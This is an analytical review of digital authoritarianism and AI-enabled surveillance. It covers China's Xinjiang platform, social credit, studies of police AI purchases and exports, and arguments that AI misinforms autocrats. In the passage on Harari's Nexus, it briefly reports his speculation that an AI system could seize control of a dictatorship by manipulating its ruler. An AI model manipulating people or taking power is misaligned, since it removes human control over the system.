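# Digital authoritarianism and AI-enabled autocratic control

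## What digital authoritarianism is and how states practise it

Digital authoritarianism is rule that regularly relies on digital repression to keep power. Digital repression is the use of digital technology to monitor, censor, manipulate or punish people in order to deter challenges to the state. China is the best-known case, but many other governments use the same methods, and democracies buy much of the same equipment. An autocracy is a government whose rulers the public cannot remove through free and fair elections. Autocracies spied on people and silenced them long before computers existed, so the open question is what digital technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, changes. Some researchers think AI makes autocrats safer. Others think it leaves them badly informed and prone to serious mistakes. Still others worry that more advanced systems might make an autocracy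 permanent or bring one to a country that is now democratic.

### Loyalty and information

Autocrats depend on police, soldiers and officials, any of whom may disobey, shirk their duties or turn against the ruler. Hiring more of them helps control the public, but it also puts more armed people in a position to overthrow the ruler.

Authoritarian rulers also have an information problem, because people who fear punishment hide what they think. Rulers therefore do not know who is loyal or what is going wrong. Harsher rule makes this worse, since a lack of protest is weak evidence of support when complaining is dangerous. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) puts knowledge first among the things a dictator needs. Before rulers can steer what people do or believe, they have to find out who might challenge them and what those people are planning.

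The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, used people to tackle the information problem. By 1989 it had about 90,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 unofficial informers in a country of some 16 million. The informers reported on colleagues, neighbours and sometimes their own spouses. But informers need handlers, and somebody has to read their reports. The regime had to trust all of these people to be loyal, so gathering information this way made the loyalty problem bigger. Despite this surveillance, the regime collapsed in the autumn of 1989.

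The internet at first seemed likely to make life even harder for such regimes. In 2011 protesters in Tunisia and Egypt used Facebook and Twitter to organise and to show the world what was happening. Egypt's government cut off nearly the whole country's internet at the end of January, and President Hosni Mubarak fell two weeks later. *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* (Xiao Qiang, 2019) describes how Chinese citizens also used the internet to read uncensored news, speak their minds and even organise protests, before the authorities turned the same systems to their own purposes. Social networks can also help the authorities, because organising a protest on one leaves a list of its supporters on a server. After the early euphoria, more and more political scientists began to study what autocrats do with digital tools.

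### Techniques, and what AI adds to them

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. His paper *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) defines digital repression as states' use of information and communications technology to surveil, intimidate, coerce and harass opponents, in order to penalise them and to deter activities or beliefs that challenge the state. Because the definition includes deterrence, a camera that never catches anyone can still be a tool of repression if people stay at home because of it.

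He distinguishes five techniques:

- **Surveillance** runs from phone tapping and spyware to facial recognition. Schlumberger and colleagues describe the probes that Russia fits to network cables to screen traffic, and Kazakhstan's attempt to make every internet user install a government certificate that would have exposed encrypted browsing to officials.
- **Censorship** includes blocking sites and removing posts, but also flooding a topic with distractions and passing vague laws against "false news" or insults to a monarch.
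- **Social manipulation and disinformation** is the work of state media, trolls and automated accounts that pretend to be ordinary citizens.
- **Internet shutdowns** cut off a region or a whole country, usually when the government expects trouble.
- **Persecution of online users** means arrests and violence against people for what they post.

His 2019 taxonomy also lists state hacking as a separate category. In *Digital Authoritarianism*, Gohdes, Koh and Schumann (2025) sort the same practices by whether the ruler wants to manufacture support, reduce the threat from existing opponents, or prevent opposition from forming. They put both mass surveillance and the deterrent effect of letting people know about it under prevention.

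Most of these practices do not need AI, but Feldstein (2019) argues in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* that AI connects other tools of repression and makes each more useful. For example, software can check live video against a database of millions of faces. In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression*, he names three advantages for autocrats. First, software takes over tracking and monitoring that people used to do, so the ruler depends less on security forces who might seize power. Second, AI costs less than traditional surveillance. Third, it works especially well against challenges from outside the regime, such as mass protest, as opposed to plots within it.

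Software solves only part of the information problem. It can read every message, which lets states monitor far more communication. It is not clear that it can reveal what a frightened population honestly thinks, and much of the disagreement about AI and autocracy is over whether it can.

### Counting countries

Feldstein also tried to find out how far the technology had spread. His AI Global Surveillance Index of 2019 recorded whether each of 176 countries had three kinds of technology: "smart city" or "safe city" platforms with a public-security function, facial recognition, and smart policing, which means feeding police data into software that predicts or flags crime. One full-time researcher and some volunteers compiled the index from news stories, company documents and reports, mostly from 2017 to 2019, and graded the sources by reliability.

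At least 75 countries used AI for surveillance. Of these, 64 used facial recognition, 56 used smart city platforms and 52 used smart policing. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, sometimes with soft loans from the Chinese state, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. American firms supplied 32, including IBM (11 countries), Palantir (nine) and Cisco (six). French, German, Israeli and Japanese companies also sold the technology. These figures are now seven years old and out of date.

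The index records the presence of surveillance technology, not its repressive use, which people who quote the "75 countries" tend to forget. By this measure, 51% of advanced democracies had AI surveillance, against 37% of closed autocracies, but this does not mean that the democracies were more repressive. Feldstein acknowledges the problem and says that the quality of a country's governance determines whether surveillance turns into repression. Even presence was hard to establish, because some companies had reason to boast about their systems and others to hide them. A Thai technology expert told him that the much-advertised smart city in Phuket had turned out to be free Wi-Fi for tourists.

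*The Rise of Digital Repression* (Feldstein, 2021) argues that a government's digital strategy depends on how repressive it already is, its leaders, the capacity of the state and its technological development. A government that does not usually jail critics will not necessarily start doing so because it has bought surveillance cameras. The field research covers three countries that look quite different from China, and very little of the repression it describes requires machine learning. Thai courts imprison people for online posts under the law against insulting the monarchy. In the Philippines under Rodrigo Duterte, large numbers of pro-government accounts harassed critics and spread falsehoods. Ethiopian governments have repeatedly switched off the internet during unrest.

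The most recent version of this work is Feldstein (2026), in *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)*, which covers the years 2004 to 2024. It takes eight indicators from the Digital Society Project, a survey of country experts, and combines them by factor analysis, a statistical method for extracting what several measurements have in common. The eight are:

- internet filtering
- internet shutdowns
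- blocking of social media
- censorship of social media
- false information from the government
- false information from political parties
- arrests for political content online
- monitoring of social media

Four more indicators form a separate index of capacity, such as whether a government could filter or shut down the internet. The 2019 index did not make this distinction between practice and capacity, which lets researchers study how practice varies with regime type. However, none of the twelve indicators isolates AI or measures facial recognition, so a country could install facial recognition cameras on every corner without any change in its repression score.

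### China's apparatus

A close study of one country can show what an index cannot, and the evidence is richest for China. The Communist Party used to monitor people through work units, residence registration and secret personal files, which suited a population that rarely moved. Economic reform after 1979 made people more mobile and weakened these methods, and the protests of 1989 persuaded the leadership that it needed new ones. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, a May 2019 Human Rights Watch report, describes how the Ministry of Public Security launched the Golden Shield Project around 2000. The project aimed to link police databases across the country so that officers could predict trouble and respond quickly.

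China's urban camera programme is generally called Skynet. Its rural equivalent, Sharp Eyes, started around 2016 and takes its name from a Mao-era slogan about the sharp eyes of the masses. Human Rights Watch (2019) cites a market-research estimate of 176 million surveillance cameras in China in 2016 and a forecast of 626 million by 2020. Both figures include cameras in private spaces, so they don't measure how much the police could see.

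ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) examined about 76,000 Chinese government procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020. Officials were buying surveillance equipment everywhere, from the most crowded cities to tiny hamlets. The systems were partly coordinated at best, and it was unclear how well they worked. Foreign firms helped build them. An Associated Press investigation, carried by Fortune (2025), found that American companies had sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government and surveillance companies, and had brought predictive policing to the country.

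### How the Xinjiang platform works

Xinjiang, in China's far northwest, is home to about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. From late 2016 the authorities detained up to a million of them at a time, by credible estimates, in what they called political education camps. To help choose whom to detain, they used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system from the state-owned military contractor CETC. Human Rights Watch obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app officers use to communicate with IJOP and had a Berlin security firm reverse engineer it. The researchers had no password and never connected to the servers, so we know a lot about what officers see on their phones but much less about the central computers.

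The platform collects data from cameras, some with facial recognition, and from "wifi sniffers" that pick up the identifying addresses of phones and computers. It also receives ID scans from checkpoints, some of which have "data doors" that read identifiers from people's phones as they walk through. Other data come from electricity meters, parcel deliveries and petrol stations, where drivers must swipe their ID cards before filling up. Officials enter more details during home visits and street stops, including a person's blood type and height. The platform links all these data by national ID number.

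Much of the system appears to run on simple if-then rules. It flags people for investigation if they buy petrol for a car registered to someone else, use more electricity than normal, have a phone that drops off the network, or stay abroad "too long". The app lists 51 suspicious internet tools, including WhatsApp. People can also come under suspicion because of their relatives, and one category consists of people related to somebody who has a new phone number.

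The platform then sends an "investigative mission" to an officer's phone, with the person's details and the reason for the alert. The officer goes to the home, asks questions, sometimes searches the phone, and fills in a form. For unusual electricity use, the form has a drop-down menu of explanations, such as renovation or new appliances, and the officer must say whether the police should investigate further. For a match at a checkpoint, the code provides for three responses: collect information, hold the person for interrogation, or arrest them immediately.

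The app also monitors the officers. It logs their location when they file a report and scores them on the tasks they complete, so their superiors can see who is slacking. The app therefore helps the autocrat both learn what the population is hiding and check that officials do their jobs.

ICIJ, an international consortium of investigative journalists, obtained a leaked police bulletin covering one week of June 2017. That week, the platform produced the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested 706, together about two thirds of the list. The Irish Times' *China Cables* coverage adds that these names came from southern Xinjiang alone, and that police put another 2,096 people under preventive surveillance. The Chinese government called the leaked documents fabrications and said the camps were vocational training centres that prevented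 terrorism. Experts who examined the documents judged them authentic.

Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture and concluded that the platform had flagged the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour. One woman's entry cites "links to sensitive countries". She had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when the researchers rang it. About a tenth of the entries mention terrorism or extremism, but none of those alleges an act of violence.

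An official who had worked with the platform told the researchers that officers were eventually given arrest quotas and then began picking up drunks and people who quarrelled with their neighbours. Later, the officers were so tired of the endless checks that they fed people the right answers and filled in the form. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the scoring system got officers to complete their tasks but not to do them properly.

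The evidence conflicts on how much of this was AI. James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who authenticated the leaked papers for ICIJ, called the platform a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes machine learning for human judgment. The app's code suggests a cruder system and is better evidence than his description, although the central system could contain more than the app reveals. If the system was that crude, mass detention on this scale required linked databases, simple rules and a great many officials, but very little sophisticated prediction.

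The model has spread within China. CETC built a system with the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region with a large population of Hui Muslims, for about $43 million, according to a January 2020 procurement document. Kondi (2026), in *Monitoring the Frontier*, finds a common surveillance architecture in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, and purchasing networks whose design keeps them ahead of sanctions and export controls. Tatlow and Feng (2026) report in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* that her study is based on more than 300,000 government and company procurement records. Such records are strong evidence of what the state decided to buy but, like Feldstein's first index, weaker evidence of how it uses the purchases.

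### Social credit

China's Social Credit System is a patchwork of blacklists and compliance records, a large part of which concerns businesses, plus points schemes that some cities have tried out. It has not produced a single national score, although popular accounts of Chinese surveillance usually include a score that the state gives to every citizen. That idea had respectable sources, including Xiao, who wrote in 2019 that officials were working on a nationwide system to assess the conduct of every person in the country, and compared it to Orwell.

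The best-known blacklist belongs to the Supreme People's Court. It names people who have not complied with court judgments, typically by failing to pay a debt, and can bar them from buying plane or high-speed rail tickets. This is a serious penalty that a government could easily use against critics. The blacklist is separate from the police platform in Xinjiang. To help authenticate the Aksu list, Human Rights Watch checked nearly 200 detainees' ID numbers against the court's blacklist, and two matched.

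## The view that AI helps autocrats keep power

Two essays from 2018 argued that AI suits autocracy. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018) treated democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing information. Democracies spread information and decisions across many people and institutions, while dictatorships concentrate both in one place. Concentration was a handicap in the twentieth century because nobody at the centre could process everything fast enough to make good decisions, which Harari gives as one reason the Soviet economy fell behind the American one. He thinks AI could reverse this, because machine learning works better with more data. A government that ignores privacy and puts the records of a billion people in one database will get better algorithms than a society that holds partial records on a million.

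Harari's example of AI-based control is the West Bank. He writes that Israeli monitoring of calls, posts and travel lets surprisingly few soldiers control about 2.5 million Palestinians. In October 2017, however, a Palestinian labourer posted a photo of himself next to a bulldozer with the words "good morning", which Facebook's software mistranslated as "hurt them". Israeli forces arrested him and released him when they realised the mistake.

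Three months earlier in *Foreign Affairs*, Nicholas Wright, a neurologist who studies AI and politics, had argued more specifically that AI might let a country with a large, advanced economy grow richer while controlling its people, at a reasonable cost. Most political theorists believed that governments could either repress their people and stay poor or liberate them and grow rich. With AI, Wright argued, censors could let commercially useful information through and block political discussion. The state could combine tax, medical and bank records with location data to predict who was likely to dissent, much as Amazon predicts what its customers will buy. People who knew about these predictions would start to act like model citizens, and might eventually do so sincerely. Wright said such a system might not work in the long run, but noted that communism and fascism failed only after long and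 thorough attempts.

Both essays are forecasts, and some of their evidence has not held up. Wright expected China's social credit system to compute a grade for every citizen, which it has not done. Harari also applies his point about data to genetics, where it is more convincing than in politics, because a frightened person can easily pretend to support the government but can't falsify their DNA.

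### Do police buy AI because of unrest?

Five years later, Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested part of the argument on China in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They examined whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition, whether the technology then reduces unrest, and how the purchases affect the companies that sell it.

The study compared Chinese prefectures, the administrative areas below provinces. It measured unrest using GDELT, a database that automatically extracts events from news reports, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. It measured purchases by searching about three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matching the sellers to a list of 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms. The search found 28,023 contracts for public-security AI, meaning facial-recognition systems that police and other security agencies buy. One police department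 in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation), police purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before unrest, so the police seem to have reacted to unrest rather than anticipated it.

This correlation could still mislead, because a booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used weather as an instrument, meaning something that affects police purchases only through its effect on unrest. A storm can keep a crowd at home, or cause hardship that brings people out to protest, but it is unlikely to give police any other reason to buy facial recognition. If purchases also rise after the unrest that weather accounts for, the unrest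 is probably causing them.

Weather matters most on days when people already have something to protest about. The economists therefore combined 18 weather measures with each other and with an indicator of whether unrest occurred anywhere else in China that day. They used LASSO, a statistical method, to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. With this instrument, the effect on purchases rose to about 0.38 standard deviations. But the method splits the data at random, and 0.38 comes from a single seed. The median over 100 seeds was 0.24, which is close to the simple estimate and a better figure to quote.

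The result's weak point is its instrument. Weather alone barely predicts unrest in China. The instrument works because it also includes unrest elsewhere, which is not random in the way that weather is.

### Does the technology reduce unrest?

This is harder to establish. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether unrest-prone weather produces less unrest in places that already own more AI. In simplified form, their model is:

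*unrest = a × AI stock + b × unrest-prone weather + c × (AI stock × unrest-prone weather)*

The full model also controls for fixed differences between prefectures, changes over time and local economic conditions. "AI stock" is the public-security AI the prefecture had bought by the previous quarter. "Unrest-prone weather" is the amount of unrest the LASSO method predicts. All these quantities are in standard deviations from the average.

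They estimated *b* at 0.92 and *c* at −0.23. So in a prefecture with an average AI stock, a one-unit increase in unrest-prone weather raises unrest by 0.92. Where the AI stock is one standard deviation higher, the same increase raises unrest by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a quarter less. The remaining coefficient, *a*, is about −0.01, so under average conditions more AI makes almost no difference. AI seems to limit surges in unrest without reducing it much the rest of the time.

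The estimate is also imprecise. The standard error on *c* is 0.12, so the true reduction could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about half. The result is significant at the 5% level in two of the four versions of the model, and only at the 10% level in the other two.

The effect is larger when police also buy high-resolution cameras. Beraja and colleagues write that a one-standard-deviation increase in the combined stock halves the effect of unrest-prone weather, though their coefficients (0.91 and −0.57) imply a cut of about 62%. Cameras alone have no measurable effect. This is some of the best evidence that the AI matters, because if only the feeling of being watched counted, cameras without recognition software should deter people just as well.

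Perhaps prefectures that buy AI are simply better run, or have tougher officials. The economists checked several such explanations:

- AI that hospitals, schools and other non-security bodies bought had no significant effect on unrest.
- Past unrest did not change how a prefecture responded to the weather.
- Neither did local leaders' chances of promotion, which might have made them keener to keep order.
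- The result barely changed when they took police hiring into account.

These checks make the causal interpretation more plausible, but they can't rule out the effects of other things a nervous local government might do in the same months, such as recruiting informers.

The data may also miss unrest, because GDELT counts only events reported in the news and the Chinese state controls the country's media. The economists reply that censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone. They also found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity, and similar numbers of events in other sources such as Radio Free Asia. Even so, a local protest is much less serious than a threat to the Communist Party's rule, and people in China have continued to protest. Beraja and colleagues say they do not regard AI as the main source of China's political stability.

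The study is also relevant to the loyalty problem. It found that a year after buying AI, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers and assigning a larger share of their recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. This fits Feldstein's claim that software reduces a ruler's dependence on security forces. But the finding covers only new recruits to local police, and a ruler who fears a coup has more reason to worry about the army.

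### What the sellers gain

Autocracies have traditionally been bad at innovation, partly because inventors fear that the state will take what they build. Beraja and colleagues found that repression can instead increase innovation in the AI industry. Firms that won their first police contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter had produced about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, probably because police contracts give firms money and access to huge amounts of government data, such as street video, on which they can train algorithms for other uses.

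The contracts also tripled the likelihood that a firm would start exporting, from a very low base. Firms without contracts did not seem to lose out. The economists call the resulting cycle "AI-tocracy", in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases improve the technology, and better technology strengthens the regime. They tested each link only for facial recognition and cannot tell whether the boom drew talent and money away from other kinds of AI.

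### Selling surveillance abroad

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists, Beraja, Kao and colleagues, studied overseas trade in the technology. They started from the sources behind Feldstein's 2019 index and searched company websites and news reports for deals between 2008 and 2021. The April 2025 version of the study counts 1,636 deals, of which Chinese firms made 250 and American firms 215. China's lead is larger when measured by the number of countries it sold to, with 83 of the 100 largest economies compared with 57 for the United States. The economists know the price of only about 5% of the deals, so these figures are a poor guide to the value of the trade.

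China's surveillance AI deals split almost evenly between mature democracies and a combined group of autocracies and weak democracies. But its other advanced exports, such as robotics and genomics, show no tilt towards less democratic buyers. Relative to that baseline, being an autocracy or weak democracy raises the chance of buying surveillance AI from China by about 22 percentage points. American exports show no comparable bias.

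In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest goes with a 7 to 10 percentage point rise in the chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that year. The economists found no such rise in the years before or after, in purchases from the United States, or among mature democracies. However, "unrest" has a much looser meaning here than in the China study and includes events such as investigations and expressions of disapproval.

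Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw larger declines in the quality of their elections. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a government's move towards tighter control, since a ruler who buys facial recognition may also be harassing the opposition. They do not conclude that the imports caused the decline. Two of their other results support the joint-outcome explanation. Imports of American surveillance AI are associated with a similar, though less certain, decline, and the same governments also buy more Chinese weapons when unrest rises.

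Democracies have tried to restrict this trade, mainly through rules for their own companies. In 2019 the US government put Hikvision, SenseTime and other Chinese surveillance firms on its Entity List, which limits their access to American technology. Since 2021, exporters in the European Union have needed a licence for some surveillance technology if they know it may be used for internal repression. Three of the 23 American firms in the trade data also limit their own sales. IBM restricts sales by type of regime, Microsoft does not sell to police departments, and Google does not sell to governments.

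These measures probably don't keep the technology from an autocrat who wants it, because Chinese companies can still sell to third countries. Kondi found purchasing networks in China that were designed to stay ahead of export controls. To test whether American firms' policies explain why China's sales lean towards autocracies and weak democracies, Beraja and colleagues looked only at deals from before 2018, when Microsoft introduced the first such policy. The sales already leaned that way, though less strongly, so American firms' withdrawal can't explain the pattern. The data end in 2021, which is too early to judge the European rules.

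In a commentary on their findings, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) compare surveillance AI to pollution, because people who have no part in a sale can lose civil liberties as a result. They call for careful regulation that would still let consumers and firms benefit from facial recognition. In their trade study, they add that countries would have to commit credibly to enforcing any such rules, which seems difficult when the largest exporter is also the largest autocracy.

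### Protest, violence and survival across countries

If digital tools help autocrats, comparisons across many regimes should also show the effect. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) makes this comparison for dictatorships from 2001 to 2017. (This is Joseph Wright, not the Nicholas Wright who wrote the 2018 essay.) Protest was a sensible starting point because it had become a more common cause of dictatorships' collapse. Protests ended 16% of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000 and 23% of those that fell after 2000, while the share ended by coups dropped from about a third to 9%.

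They built an index of digital repression from six expert ratings, taken from the same survey that Feldstein's latest index uses. When a regime's score rose by one point, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance of any protest the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58%. The number of protests fell too. In Cambodia, for example, the government temporarily blocked Facebook after the disputed 2013 election, set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet and took more control of telecoms firms. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. The government also used much ordinary force, so it is unclear from this case how much the digital measures contributed.

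Frantz and colleagues found that torture and political killings increased with digital repression rather than declining. They argue that surveillance helps the authorities identify whom to target, which makes violence more precise and less likely to provoke a backlash. Egypt's government, for instance, put spyware on dissidents' phones and used what it learned to help arrest at least 33 people. Gohdes similarly found that internet surveillance in Syria went with more targeted violence, and that the government killed more indiscriminately where it could not monitor people.

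The evidence that digital repression helps regimes survive is much weaker. Regimes that used more of it were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, against an average risk of 3.7%. That is a large difference, but it lost statistical significance when the researchers used other standard methods. When they looked at changes within each regime over time, the effect was close to zero. Only 41 regimes in the data collapsed, so the study could easily have missed a real effect, but it does not establish that digital repression keeps dictators in office.

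The index does not isolate AI either, and a government can score highly just by switching off the internet. The more recent trade study does cover AI and allows a rough comparison. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought an above-median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. The gap is large, but it rests on only six countries that made the transition, and rulers who are determined to stay in power may simply buy more surveillance AI.

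### Silence in Kazakhstan

Surveillance can also work before anyone protests, by making people afraid to speak. Wright made this argument about self-censorship, and Karpa's *Surveillance Silences the Informed* tested a version of it in a November 2023 survey of 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. Less than two years earlier, the government had put down mass protests in which more than 200 people died. Karpa randomly gave some respondents a short reminder that the government can access their online activity. Others read that encryption protected their answers, and a control group got only the standard instructions. Everyone then answered a harmless question about working hours and three sensitive ones about protest, sanctions on Russia and the war in Ukraine.

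The reminder raised the share of people who chose "prefer not to answer" by 3.3 percentage points on the sensitive questions and had no effect on the harmless one. The promise of encryption did not make people more open. Nearly all of the effect of the reminder came from people who follow foreign media, who are normally the most willing to give an opinion. Their refusals rose by 6.1 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.9 points for everyone else.

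Everyone in the control group also lives under surveillance, so the experiment measures only what a reminder adds, and the full effect of surveillance may be larger than three points. The experiment did not mention AI, and declining to answer a survey question is a much milder form of silence than staying away from a protest. Karpa argues that this silence helps the regime, because opponents who don't know how many others agree with them find it hard to organise. The silence also adds to the ruler's information problem, because opinion polls will overstate support for the government if the best-informed citizens stop answering.

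## The view that AI leaves autocrats misinformed and prone to error

Misleading opinion polls are only part of an autocrat's information problem. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace (2022), three political scientists, argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI will make the problem worse. They describe every political system as a feedback loop, in which a government tries a policy, finds out how it went and adjusts. Democracies learn from elections, the press and open opposition. Autocracies suppress most of this and rely on substitutes, such as petitions, secret opinion surveys and statistics. The argument then has four steps:

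1. Fear and censorship distort the data. Citizens hide their opinions, and officials manipulate the numbers that decide their careers. In China, local officials could win promotion through rapid economic growth, so they often inflated the figures or left debt and pollution to their successors.
2. Machine-learning models learn the distortion. If software learns from arrest records what a dissident looks like, it learns whom the police already distrusted.
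3. The government acts on the results. It sends more police after the suspect group, they make more arrests, and the new arrests seem to confirm the prediction.
4. Nobody corrects the error. Democracies have biased algorithms too, but people can protest, sue or vote. In an autocracy the officials and the software may share the same prejudices.

The evidence is strongest for the first step. *Juking the Stats* explains that central governments use economic statistics as a cheap way to monitor local officials, giving those officials a reason to falsify them. China built an online disease-reporting system after the 2003 SARS epidemic, but when a new virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials didn't use it. They punished a doctor who raised the alarm and kept announcing "no new cases" until important political meetings were over. Dishonesty caused this failure, not an algorithm. Farrell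 (2023) later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*.

AI could also improve a ruler's information. Leaders who can watch a riot live don't need a report from county officials, who may distort it to protect their careers. But cameras show only what happens in front of them, and somebody still has to choose which of the millions of feeds the leaders see.

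Even a badly misinformed regime can survive. Farrell and colleagues cite the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed some 30 million people while provincial officials hid the truth. The Communist Party stayed in power. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* formally models how such errors arise. Repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but makes losing power later worse for him. He therefore values loyalty over competence, and the resulting poor advice makes serious mistakes more likely. This mechanism doesn't depend on AI, and the model allows for regimes that survive disastrous decisions. A misinformed ruler's own people and those in neighboring countries may be in more danger than the ruler.

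Harari, whose 2018 essay Farrell was trying to rebut, has since found reasons for dictators to fear AI. In *Nexus* (2024) he points out that a regime can't frighten a chatbot into silence. It is also hard to train a chatbot on official double-talk. Russia's constitution, for example, promises free speech, and a chatbot that took the promise literally would contradict the government. He also argues that an AI system could take control of a dictatorship more easily than of a democracy, because it would only have to manipulate one suspicious person at the top. He compares this to the Roman emperor Tiberius, who came to depend on the commander of his guard, Sejanus, for information. This second argument is speculative. Researchers have tested something close to the first, and found that Chinese chatbots so far mostly say little about Chinese politics.

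### Does censorship starve the censors' own software?

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested whether AI models learn the distortion that repression causes in people's posts. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, he describes an "authoritarian data problem" in which the more a state represses people, the less their posts reveal and the worse an AI trained on those posts performs.

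In the experiment Farrell describes, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and scored them with a political-sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. He found that censorship AI became less accurate as repression increased, especially during political crises, when censors need it most. Adding more Weibo data hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter helped a lot because they contained the kind of language that Weibo users avoid.

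Censors in autocracies therefore benefit from free speech elsewhere. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) add that data flow the other way too, so censorship and propaganda can affect AI built in democracies. For example, they had found in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) that language models trained on the censored encyclopedia Baidu Baike associated democracy and freedom with very different adjectives than models trained on Chinese Wikipedia did. Foreign data can help censors only to a limited extent, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2026) notes, because the coded language people use on Weibo and WeChat may look nothing like a post on Twitter.

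The data problem is probably smaller for censors today than it was in Yang's experiment. Large language models are trained on text from around the world, including uncensored Chinese writing, so a censor who uses one already has much of what the Twitter posts supplied. But finding out what people think when they post nothing is harder than spotting dissent in a post, and better software for spotting dissent does little to help with it.

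### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that even with good data, prediction would leave autocrats with a "calibration dilemma". Software that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a score, and someone has to decide how high a score justifies action. With a lower threshold, the software flags more harmless people as threats (false positives), and with a higher one it misses more real threats (false negatives).

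Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A city has 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are organising against the government.

| System | Organisers caught | Organisers missed | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose setting: catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 |
| Strict setting: catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 70 | 30 | about 1,000 |
| Better model: catches 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 99 | 1 | about 100 |
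| Loose setting plus an independent second check of equal accuracy | 98 | 2 | about 100 |

With the loose setting, only about 1% of the people on the list are organisers (99 out of 10,098). The system wrongly lists a small share of the harmless people, but there are 999,900 of them. With the strict setting, about 6.5% of the people on the list are organisers, but the system misses 30 organisers.

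The third row shows that a better model can reduce both kinds of error until about half the people on the list are real organisers. Some trade-off always remains, but Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. The fourth row shows that a cheap second check can do nearly as well as a better model, provided it makes different mistakes from the first check. If both checks rely on the same phone records, both will wrongly flag someone with innocent calls to a relative abroad. A language model that reads the flagged people's messages adds new evidence and costs far less than sending an officer to each door.

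Their other two arguments are stronger. People change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, for example by leaving their phones at home. Officials suppress alerts when their superiors want calm and inflate them when their superiors want vigilance. Vendors also exaggerate how reliable their products are. A regime will also struggle to measure its own error rate, since a person in detention can't show that they would have done nothing if left free.

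A ruler may not mind false positives. In Xinjiang, the authorities detained large numbers of people for lawful, non-violent behaviour. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect false positives to cause a backlash, but a heavily policed minority has few ways to hit back. The dilemma is more serious when the errors affect people whose cooperation the regime needs. It is less serious when the police already have a suspect, and the two researchers accept that AI is good at identifying known people, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human review.

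### Zero-covid and the White Paper protests

Their main example is China's zero-covid policy. Phone apps gave people a green, yellow or red health code, and a red code could confine them to their homes. Many people got red codes without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Nationwide protests followed in November, and on 7 December the government announced its broadest easing of the restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call such cycles of tightening and abrupt loosening "threshold whiplash".

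The example doesn't fit the theory very well. Health codes sorted people by their risk of infection, not by how likely they were to oppose the government. The Henan officials abused the system on purpose, which no choice of threshold would have prevented. When the government loosened its controls, it gave up a health policy and went on to punish some of the protesters. It also had other reasons to change course. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves mention economic and administrative strain, and the Omicron variant spread so easily that containing it took massive lockdowns.

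The episode fits the argument of *Spirals of Delusion* better. Before the November protests, Farrell and colleagues described zero-covid as a policy that succeeded by one crude measure, the number of infections, while its lockdowns left people hungry and the economy in shambles.

The November protests got their name from the blank sheets of paper that people held up, which had no words for censors to ban. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) say in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the movement had grown for months despite heavy censorship and surveillance, and ended with direct criticism of the central leadership. So surveillance on China's scale does not prevent protest in many cities at once when enough people share a grievance. We can't tell from these protests how many others surveillance prevented, or whether the leadership was surprised.

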